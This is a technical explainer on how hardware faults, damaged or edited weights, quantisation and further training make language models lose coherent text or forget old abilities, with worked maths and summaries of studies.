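The cause is much harder to identify from outside when the operator doesn't publish one. On 19 August 2026, users of Grok Lite, a web version of xAI's chatbot, began to report replies made of unrelated words. One user who asked for a PDF got a text that began "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, which relays a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem.

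The only public explanation was a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presents these words as a company statement, but Gizmodo attributes them to the Grok account, which was answering a user's complaint. If the chatbot wrote them, they are hardly evidence of the cause, because a language model can't observe the servers that run it unless someone gives it their logs. The account also noted that xAI's status page listed no incidents and advised users to start a new chat, although some had refreshed the page and still got gibberish. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) describes the problem as resolved.

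The reports are weak evidence for a runtime fault rather than damaged weights. Damaged weights would have affected every request to that model, yet TechCrunch's tests found nothing wrong, and The American Bazaar knew of no similar replies from Grok within the social network X. However, Grok Lite may use different weights from the version on X, and xAI may have put a faulty new version on only some of its servers. Anyone with access to those servers could have settled the question by running the same weights on a reference implementation.

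### Silent data corruption

Hardware can also be at fault. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that the usual protection, error-correcting codes in memory, doesn't catch these errors because it doesn't check whether an addition or multiplication was right. The codes typically repair one wrong bit and detect two, but only in stored data.

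The harm a wrong bit does depends on its position. When the researchers flipped bits during training, only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, measurably affected the model's test results. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the number's lowest bit gives about 0.504.

A defective processor that only runs a finished model can affect the replies from that machine but not the weights. If the processor is used in training, its errors can enter the updates and permanently change the weights. Every copy of the finished model then has the same damage and the same checksum, and a reference implementation will reproduce the bad text.

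In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their software produced bit-for-bit identical results on healthy machines, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The corruption changed the gradients, the numbers that determine each weight update, by at most 5.1% of their size. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss (the average negative log-probability that training reduces) was nearly identical on all machines, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones.

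This kind of drift doesn't always harm the model. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most of the models from faulty machines did about as well as those from the healthy one. Their answers differed no more than when the researchers shuffled the training data differently. But one model scored 0% on a reading test called CosmosQA, where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. It was trained on machine 6, and it failed because its loss spiked shortly before training ended. Similar spikes on other machines came earlier, and those models recovered. Machine 6 also produced normal models on two other tests, so a good result from one training run doesn't prove that the hardware is sound.

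Experiments with deliberate faults show more clearly what the harm depends on, although their fault rates are far higher than those of real machines. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, about once every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, a model with 1.3 billion weights had a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.26 without the faults. Across the models they tested, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Repeating a step whenever the size of the weight updates jumped suspiciously prevented the drop in quality and slowed training by only about 1%.

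The effect of a fault in the forward pass, which calculates the predictions, depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted results in two small models. Errors in values or feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that later training mostly corrected. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest increase by the end. The softmax keeps these errors from producing conspicuously large numbers, but the model still attends to the wrong words and learns from the result. A developer who watches only for spikes in the loss would miss these errors.

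Defective processors are hard to catch because they fail irregularly. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. Most incidents had triggered no alarm in the training software. When the researchers ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, only one run went wrong. At that rate, a developer would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

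*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance, reports that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Some GPUs failed only on particular input data, and about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation, so testing new hardware is not enough. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. Several had loss spikes at different steps, and others had none. A bug in the code would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and later confirmed that a GPU was defective.

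The researchers' diagnostic system replays the actual training job, with its original checkpoint and data, on two groups of GPUs. It fixes the random seeds and the order of operations so that healthy groups produce bit-for-bit identical results, and it compares short fingerprints of the groups' intermediate results. Once the fingerprints show which part of the cluster is faulty, engineers can remove it and resume training on healthy machines. Meanwhile, the system replays the suspicious step in more detail on the removed machines and finds the first wrong result and the GPU that computed it.

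## How a small change to the weights can stop coherent text

Once a developer has ruled out the runtime, damaged weights are the likely cause of bad text. The number of damaged weights does not reliably predict the harm. Setting one particular weight of the nearly seven billion in Llama-7B to zero makes the model write gibberish, but setting 7,000 other large weights to zero makes it only slightly worse.

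### How an error spreads

Suppose damaged weights cause one layer to add a wrong vector *e* to a hidden state *h*. The next layer then receives h + e instead of h. If F(h) is what that layer would normally add, the error after the layer is

e′ = e + F(h + e) − F(h)

The residual stream carries an existing error *e* past a layer unchanged, and the layer adds F(h + e) − F(h), the change that *e* causes in its output. The error grows if this change points the same way as *e*, stays about the same if the change is small, and mostly cancels if the change is close to −*e*. The same process repeats in every later layer. An error at the first token can spread furthest because attention heads at every later position can read from it.

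The size of the error relative to the hidden state matters because each layer normalises its input. If the hidden state *h* has a length of 100 and the error *e* has a length of 1, the error turns *h* by at most about 0.6 degrees. An error as long as *h* and at right angles to it turns *h* by 45 degrees, and later layers may then have to process a vector unlike any they received in training.

Damage also spreads from token to token. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 13% of 200-token replies will contain no errors. If the chance is 0.1%, 82% will contain none. These figures assume that one error doesn't make the next more likely, which is optimistic because every wrong token becomes part of the input for later predictions. Claude often recovered from the isolated errors that faulty servers caused, but a model with badly damaged weights is less likely to recover because the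 same damage affects every prediction.

### Why most damage has little effect

Random damage is usually mild. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.2-3B to zero. They use "neuron" for any single value that a matrix outputs, not only for values inside a feed-forward layer. Removing 100 neurons from the up matrices raised perplexity from 13.5 to 13.8 on average, and removing 1,000 raised it to 24.7. Perplexity had a standard deviation of 19 across the 100 trials with 1,000 neurons, so a few trials probably removed important neurons. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the attention layers raised perplexity only to 14.1.

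Redundancy can limit the damage when part of a network fails. In pythia-1b, for example, if the main attention head that carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb failed, a second head would still carry some of that information.

Later layers can also compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed the output of individual attention layers and found that another attention layer often made up for part of the loss. Late feed-forward layers also helped, because they normally lower the logit of the most probable token and lowered it less after the lesion. Normalisation can have a similar effect. If a lesion shortens the last hidden state by 10%, the final normalisation enlarges what remains by 11%, including other components' contributions to the right answer.

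These mechanisms work only if other components hold the missing information or can react to its loss. A few sites have no such backup.

### One weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a weight of this kind and called it a super weight. In Llama-7B, it is in the down matrix of layer 2 (counting from 0) and connects neuron 7003 to entry 3968 of the hidden state. They set it to zero and compared the result with a model that kept this weight but had its 7,000 other largest weights removed. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, accuracy on one of those tests (LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage), and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

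| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Average accuracy doesn't fall to zero because the other six tests are multiple-choice, and a model that guessed on them would still score about 29% overall. LAMBADA has no answer options, so its score better indicates what happened to the model's text.

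Removing the super weight makes the model more likely to predict function words and punctuation. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was removed, its top prediction was "the", with a probability of 9.0%.

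One weight can have this effect because of what it multiplies. Each entry that the down matrix outputs is a sum of products:

yⱼ = x₁Wⱼ₁ + x₂Wⱼ₂ + x₃Wⱼ₃ + …

At one position, neuron 7003 already has an exceptionally large value, and the super weight is also large. Their product is so much bigger than the other terms that it almost entirely determines the output. Yu and colleagues call this output a super activation. It stays the same size through the layers above, and removing the super weight shrinks it by 75%.

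This also makes super weights easy to find. A developer runs one prompt and records the largest input and the largest output of each layer's down matrix. Where both spike, the input's position gives the super weight's column and the output's position gives its row. The developer removes that weight and repeats the search until the extreme values are gone. Sorting the weights by size wouldn't work, because the super weight isn't the largest.

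Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, though Phi-3-mini had six. Instruction-tuned models had them at the same coordinates as their base models. A developer with a possibly damaged model can therefore compare these few weights with those in an undamaged copy before starting a longer search.

Restoring the super activation while leaving the super weight at zero recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores match the intact model's to two decimal places while the others are well below it, and the matches could come from a copying error in the table. Perplexity was still 721, so the super weight must also affect the text in ways that don't depend on the super activation.

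### Massive activations and attention sinks

Super activations belong to a wider class called massive activations, which are entries of the hidden state hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Massive activations usually occur at the first token. In later layers, many attention heads give most of their attention to that token, called an attention sink, even when it is irrelevant to the rest of the text.

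The usual explanation for sinks is that a head's shares of attention have to add up to one, even when no earlier word is useful. The head can then put most of its attention on the first token. If that token's value vector is close to zero, a head that gives it 95% of its attention adds almost nothing to the residual stream for the current word.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how the sink forms in Llama-2-7B. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average over several value vectors. Averaging reduces variance; for example, the mean of four unrelated vectors has only a quarter of their variance. After the first attention layers, the first token therefore has an unusual hidden state, which strongly activates neuron 7890 of the feed-forward layer in layer 1. The down matrix sends nearly all of this neuron's output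 to entry 2533 of the hidden state.

Yu and colleagues list a super weight with these same numbers for the same model, connecting neuron 7890 to entry 2533 in layer 1. One study found the connection by looking for spikes and the other by tracing attention.

The next normalisation step shrinks the other entries and so turns the massive activation into a fixed signal. In layer 2, entry 2533 of the normalised hidden state is 1.26, while the average size of an entry is 0.0048. The first token's key is therefore almost the same whatever the word is. In many heads, the queries of later tokens point in a similar direction to this key, so the dot products are large and the first token gets most of the attention.

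Li and colleagues tested the start of this chain by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens. It became a new attention sink. Increasing the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but making the output vector longer did not. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a later step by removing what the first feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B adds to the first token's hidden state. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers give the first token an average of at least 30% of their attention. After the removal, none did. Some models, such as Pythia-410m and Qwen2-7B, build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing a single stage had only a partial effect.

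Attention sinks form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing the position encoding greatly weakened the sink in that model. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B start at layer 7, where normalisation and the feed-forward layer together amplify the first token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Timing alone therefore can't establish cause and effect in Llama, so the lesions are more important as evidence.

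A developer also can't predict the affected entries from a model's design. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. No two copies shared any of their three largest entries. In the copy studied most closely, the three entries had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000, so chance events early in training appear to fix which entries are largest.

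It is less clear whether losing the sink stops coherent text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' lesion shows that the massive activation causes the sink, but that result concerns attention and hidden states, not text quality. The partial recovery in Llama-7B suggests that massive activations account for some of the harm. A plausible reason is that heads that normally add almost nothing begin to add irrelevant information, which later layers have never had to process.

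Models can be trained from the start without strong sinks. Li and colleagues trained small models of 152 million weights with an extra normalisation step in each attention head, which greatly weakened the sinks. Over four runs, these models reached a slightly lower loss than standard ones (2.74 against 2.78). However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that using fewer but larger heads strengthened sinks and also improved perplexity. Larger heads can improve a model for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that sinks are useful.

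A trained model is different because its other weights have adapted to the sink. Shi and colleagues got small improvements by weakening the massive activation's influence on attention, and concluded that weakening sinks is better than removing them. A developer who finds extreme values in a model should therefore not delete them as if they were errors.

### Critical neurons and the sudden threshold

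Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss makes a model collapse. They searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, in two stages:

1. They added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times, recorded how much each neuron's value changed, and ranked the neurons by the average change.
2. They set the neurons to zero in order of rank, one more each time, until perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold.

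The table shows how many neurons this took in five of the models and what happened to perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

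Llama-3-8B's average loss per token rises from ln 10.88, or 2.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to ln 1,480,000, or 14.21 nats. This increase of about 11.8 nats means that the probability the model assigns to the right token falls by a factor of about 136,000 on average.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256 and a loss of 11.76 nats. The damaged model's loss is about 2.4 nats higher, so it gives the right token about a twelfth of the probability that uniform guessing would. It must therefore be giving most of the probability to wrong tokens. The replies are consistent with this, as Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with long rows of slashes or backslashes, and Qwen2.5-72B answered with a jumble of symbols and stray characters.

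Most of the critical neurons are outputs of down matrices in the first and last few layers. Each of these outputs is one of the numbers that a feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state. Removing 1,000 highly ranked neurons from the up or gate matrices did far less harm than removing a few from the down matrices. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, removing the 1,000 neurons raised perplexity to about 500, while removing four from the down matrices raised it to 387,000.

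The collapse is sudden. When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model built on Llama gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron removed. With two removed, the probability was 0.46, and "Paris" was still the top answer. Removing a third cut the probability by a factor of about 90,000, to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were then more probable.

To find out whether only the last neuron was important, Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. In the 1-billion-weight model, any one of the four was enough to prevent a collapse. Perplexity was 17.9 at first, at most 18.5 with any one neuron removed and at most 24.9 with any three removed, but it reached 1.59 million with all four removed.

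Redundancy can hide damage. A model that has lost three of its four critical neurons still produces coherent text, and its perplexity is only somewhat worse. Losing the fourth would then destroy its language, though the same loss would be harmless in an intact model. A developer who sees a sudden collapse after a tiny change should therefore also check for damage from earlier changes.

Three points qualify the study's claim that all language models depend on a handful of neurons. The study counts a tenfold rise in perplexity as collapse, which is a low threshold, since it left Qwen2.5-32B with a perplexity of 101, far below that of uniform guessing. When the researchers required a hundredfold rise, the search found no set that caused it among that model's 1,000 top-ranked neurons. The search also adds neurons strictly in order of rank, so a set of 45 may include many that don't matter, and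 for most models nobody has tested all the combinations.

Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are more than outliers in size, because the collapse was the same with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. This rules out rounding errors, but another of their experiments suggests that the neurons still matter because they produce massive activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, setting the critical neurons' values to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.85 million, while halving them raised it only to 6.1 and reversing their sign raised it to 26. If the exact values mattered most, reversing their sign should have done at least as much harm as setting them to zero. Coherent text seems to depend mainly on the values being very large in magnitude, which fits the account of attention sinks. The researchers mention a possible link to sinks but leave it for future work.

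The same neurons remain critical after further training. Removing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B also made two older Llama 70B base models collapse. The search found the same three neurons in the DeepSeek model whether the input was in English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish, so this kind of damage should affect all of a model's languages. A loss limited to one language or one rule of grammar suggests a different cause.

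### When the model also processes images

Models that describe images help show whether this fragility lies in the language part. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested two such models in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*. Each has a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a connecting module, and a language model that writes the description.

In LLaVA-1.5, removing four output neurons from the language model's down matrices, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 (the second-to-last layer), raised perplexity several thousandfold. The same four neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object in the images. LLaVA-1.5's language model descends from Llama-2-7B, whose super weight is also in layer 1, so the two findings may well concern the same site.

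By contrast, a model with damaged vision parts can still write fluently about an object that isn't in the picture. The researchers had to remove between 17% and 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the images, and even then, perplexity on pictures of dogs rose only from 2.2 to 7.3. Fluent but wrong descriptions therefore suggest a fault in the vision parts, while nonsense suggests damage to the language model.

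The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after the researchers removed 1,000 to 14,400 neurons, depending on the object. But they ranked its neurons by a different formula, which also used gradients, so this count isn't directly comparable with the first model's. InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned version of Llama, and removing one weight ruined Llama-7B. InstructBLIP may have seemed sturdier only because the formula ranked its critical neurons too low.

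In both models, descriptions deteriorated before perplexity rose sharply. Some contained meaningless words such as "archivi" while perplexity was still nearly normal. Lu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in the residual stream until the network can no longer correct them. This explanation is consistent with the threshold, although they did not measure the accumulation.

### Edits that break a model

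Developers sometimes change weights on purpose to correct a single fact, for instance after a company has appointed a new chief executive. This is called model editing. A well-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a down matrix W as a lookup table. The neuron values at the subject's last token act as a key *k*, and the matrix returns the vector Wk. ROME works out which vector v* would make the model give the new answer and then changes the matrix by

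ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the update affects the outputs for common keys as little as possible. Multiplying ΔW by *k* gives v* − Wk, the exact correction needed. But ΔW also changes the output for every other key that overlaps with *k*. A very large update adds large errors to the residual stream, even in sentences unrelated to the edited fact.

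In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that a single ROME edit can make a model collapse. They traced the cause in *The Fall of ROME* (2024). The software calculated some of the keys in the formula with text before the subject and some without, so the denominator combined two different keys and could come close to zero. Suppose C is the identity matrix, one key is (1, 0) and the other is (0.01, 1). Using the first key throughout gives a denominator of 1. Mixing the two gives 0.01, which makes the update a hundred times as large.

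Most of the edits that caused collapse had a subject at the start of the prompt. This fits the evidence on attention sinks, because the first token's hidden state and key are unlike those of all other tokens. Calculating every key with text before the subject prevented the collapse. A developer can guard against similar faults by rejecting any update that is unusually large compared with earlier ones. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* also recommends measuring perplexity after an edit, which takes much less computation than running a full set of benchmarks.

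Many small edits can do as much harm as one large one. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues report that with older methods, Llama 3's scores on general language tests were approaching zero after about 2,000 edits. Their own method multiplies each update by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0 for a large sample of keys K₀ that the edit should leave alone. The new matrix then gives the same output for those keys as the old one:

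(W + ΔW P)K₀ = WK₀

This protects only what the sample represents. If it contains little Spanish, for example, the edits may still damage the model's Spanish.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) showed in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that repeated edits make the edited matrix grow out of proportion to the rest of the model. Its output then makes up a growing share of the residual stream, so the edited facts become easier to recall but everything else in the stream becomes relatively weaker. By limiting this growth and stopping the optimisation of each edit as soon as the model had learned the new fact, they made 10,000 edits without a loss on their general tests. Checks on individual updates won't reveal the combined effect of thousands of small ones, so total growth is worth monitoring too.

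### Compression and its uneven effect on languages

Quantisation changes nearly all the weights, but only slightly. The simplest method spaces levels evenly between the smallest and largest weights in a block and rounds each weight to the nearest level. A single extreme weight makes this much less accurate. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so if the weights range from −0.1 to 0.1, the levels are about 0.013 apart. If the block also contains a weight of 1.5, the levels are about 0.107 apart, and nearly all the ordinary weights round to one of two or three values.

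Cutting off extreme values solves this problem but may destroy a super weight. Yu and colleagues therefore set the super weight aside before quantisation, cut off the other outliers, and then put the super weight back at full precision. This allowed simple rounding to work with much larger blocks. Developers whose compressed model produces nonsense can also try restoring the super weight. If coherent text returns, damage to that weight was the cause.

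Milder damage from compression affects some languages more than others. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) found that languages in non-Latin scripts were harmed most and that automatic tests greatly understated the harm. In Japanese, an average drop of 1.7% on those tests corresponded to a drop of 16.0% when people judged answers to realistic prompts. A compressed model can therefore pass an automatic check in a language and still write noticeably worse in it, so developers need fluent readers to compare its answers with the original model's.

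## How further training displaces older language abilities

Like quantisation, further training changes nearly all of a model's weights by small amounts. The rounding errors from quantisation point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the new data, so its changes can add up over thousands of steps. If the new data contain no examples of an older ability, nothing in training corrects the harm to it.

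### Why new data changes old answers

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) gave the first clear demonstration by training a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 4 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first list, but gradually. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss in other networks, and more training did not reliably make them better at telling studied items from new ones. Researchers call such a large loss catastrophic forgetting.

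French traces the problem to the single set of weights that a network uses for everything it has learned. Sharing weights is also what lets a network generalise to new inputs, so the weakness and the strength have the same source. The mathematics is short. Take one weight matrix W that turns an input vector *k* into an output Wk, and suppose the output for a new example k_b has an error δ_b. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by

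ΔW = −η δ_b k_bᵀ

Multiplying this change by the input of an old example, k_a, shows what happens to the old output:

ΔW k_a = −η (k_b · k_a) δ_b

The old output moves in the same direction as the new one, by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two inputs. If both inputs have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, the old output moves 60% as far as the new one. If the inputs are at right angles, it doesn't move. The movement doesn't depend on whether the old answer was right, because the old example is no longer in the training data.

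Early remedies for forgetting tried to reduce the overlap between a network's internal representations. French notes that networks with sparser representations forgot less but generalised worse.

Pretraining offered a way around this trade-off. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes Hetherington's version, in which the network is first trained on a large body of items of the same type. A network that has already learned the regularities of a structured domain, such as language, needs only small changes to fit another typical example. McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared under these conditions. This helps explain why most of the losses that Harmon and colleagues counted in current models were low or moderate. Pretraining offers less protection when the new data differ systematically from the old, for example because every document is in Basque.

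### Measuring representational drift

Representational drift is a change, during further training, in the hidden states a model produces for the same input. To measure it, a developer runs a fixed set of texts through the model before and after training and compares the hidden states layer by layer. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 prompts with fixed responses. If each checkpoint wrote its own responses, the hidden states would also differ because the text differed.

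The simplest measure is how far the average hidden state has moved. A second is how much the arrangement of the hidden states around that average has changed. Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre (2025), in *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension*, calculated both for a French model that marks names in transcribed speech, after training it further on a small dataset rich in phone numbers, email addresses and bank account numbers. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of the names it marks that are correct.

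| Type of name | F1 before | F1 after | Movement of the average | Change in arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 63.1% | 42.2% | 2.82 | 1.01 |
| People | 62.0% | 53.9% | 2.96 | 0.46 |
| Organisations | 83.6% | 79.0% | 1.28 | 0.29 |

Places lost by far the most, although the average for people moved slightly further. The researchers suspect that addresses, which contain street numbers and postcodes, overlap with the new number-like categories. Three types of name are too few to establish that changes in arrangement predict losses. However, a large movement can occur without damage. When the researchers trained the model on the old and new data together, the average for people moved 3.52 and the F1 score rose to 63.8%. The part of the model that classifies the hidden states had changed along with them.

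Many researchers summarise drift in a single number, centred kernel alignment (CKA). The hidden states of *n* tokens at one layer form a matrix H with a row for each token. After subtracting the average row from every row, the comparison of checkpoints *s* and *t* is

CKA = ‖H_sᵀH_t‖² / (‖H_sᵀH_s‖ ‖H_tᵀH_t‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another in both checkpoints, and a value near 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated.

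CKA can stay high even when training has damaged the model. If training rotated all the hidden states but not the unembedding matrix, the model would produce the wrong words, yet CKA would still be 1. CKA also depends mostly on the entries with the largest variance. Suppose one entry of a 2,048-number hidden state has a variance of 10,000, which a massive activation could produce, and the others each have a variance of 1. If training replaced the other 2,047 entries with unrelated numbers, CKA over a large sample of tokens would still exceed 0.999.

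Subtracting the average also hides some changes from CKA. If training adds the same vector to every hidden state, the subtraction removes that vector and CKA stays at exactly 1, however far the hidden states have moved. The step is still useful, because Liu and colleagues warn that a shift of the average can dominate similarity scores calculated without it. But a developer should report the movement of the average alongside CKA, because a shift of this kind can make a model fail on nearly everything it used to recall.

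### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how such a shift arises and why it sometimes goes away. They used invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts a model had learned. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the researchers randomly split the possible values of each attribute into two halves. They trained a small transformer on 2,000 people with values from the first half (set A) and 2,000 with values from the second half (set B). Then they fine-tuned it on 500 new people with values only from the second half.

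The model's recall of set A went through three phases:

1. **Collapse.** Accuracy fell to 12% by about step 50, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
2. **Recovery.** Accuracy partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although the training data contained nothing from set A.
3. **Erosion.** Accuracy then declined slowly and did not return.

Recall of set B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's values came from both halves instead, recall of both old sets declined slowly, with no collapse.

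At the low point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the values in A's half for 86% of the old facts. For example, if the right birthplace was Boston, the model would typically rank some city from B's half first but still rank Boston above the other cities in A's half. The facts were still stored, but something was raising all the values in B's half above the right answers. Researchers call this kind of loss spurious forgetting, and brief training on a few old examples can also sometimes undo it.

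### How a shared shift hides old facts

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that goes through the same three phases. It looks up each fact by a key, a vector that stands for the question, such as where a certain person was born. Questions of the same type resemble one another, so each key combines a vector μ that all keys share with a random vector *e* of its own:

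k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Both μ and *e* have length 1. The number α sets how much the keys have in common, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). One weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step scales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second matrix converts the result into logits.

The rule for interference derived above shows how new facts affect old ones. Training on a new fact moves an old hidden state in proportion to the dot product of the two keys. The shared parts contribute √α × √α = α to it. The remaining terms involve random vectors, which are nearly at right angles when they have many entries, and they differ in sign from one new fact to the next. Averaged over many new facts, they largely cancel, which leaves

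rate of change of an old hidden state ≈ −α × (average error of the new facts)

All the old hidden states therefore move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. When α is 0.5, their speed is half the size of the average error. When α is 0.1, they move at a fifth of that speed, and when α is 0, they have no shared movement.

The average error must also be large, and its size depends on the new answers. When these all come from B's half of the vocabulary, the model at first still spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves. Every error then includes the same correction towards B's half, and these corrections add up. When the new answers come from both halves, the corrections mostly cancel.

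The shared movement is also fast. In the simulation with 128 new facts and α at 0.5, the error of a single new fact reaches its own hidden state with a weight of 1/128. The part that all the errors share has a weight of 0.5, 64 times as much. The network therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns the individual answers.

Normalisation worsens the shift's effect on old facts. If the part of a hidden state that encodes its fact has length 1, and the shift has grown to length 3 at right angles to it, the whole hidden state has length √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. After normalisation, the fact-specific part makes up 1 / 3.16, or about 0.32, of the total length, so its influence on the logits is about a third of what it was before the shift. In the simulation, the fact-specific parts shrank less, losing about a third of their size. This loss and the push towards B's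 half together cut recall of set A to 17%.

Normalisation is also what reverses the shift. If *s* is the length of the shift, σ the length of the fact-specific part and *d* the number of entries in a hidden state, then

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here the margin γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions, and the margin γ_own measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_shared exceeds sγ_own and shrinks when σγ_shared is smaller.

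At the start, γ_shared is positive, which starts the shift. It drops to about zero once the model's predictions have moved to the right half, because the shared direction can't identify the right answer within that half. The sign of γ_own then determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. With σ = 1 and s = 3, a γ_own of −2 makes the expression in brackets 0 + 6, so the shift grows. The model is still confidently wrong about the individual new facts, and shrinking the fact-specific parts reduces the error. Once it has learned those facts, γ_own becomes positive. A value of 2 makes the expression 0 − 6, and the shift shrinks, because a long shift now obscures the right answers to the new questions as well. The old hidden states move back along with the new ones.

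Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_shared, which has no term that reduces the shift. In the simulations, the network then never recovered the old facts. The formula above assumes that *s* and σ are the same for all new facts. A fuller version without this assumption matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

Erosion, by contrast, occurs because each new fact also disturbs old hidden states through small random overlaps between its key and the keys of old facts. These disturbances differ from fact to fact, and no term in the equations counteracts them. When the simulated network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

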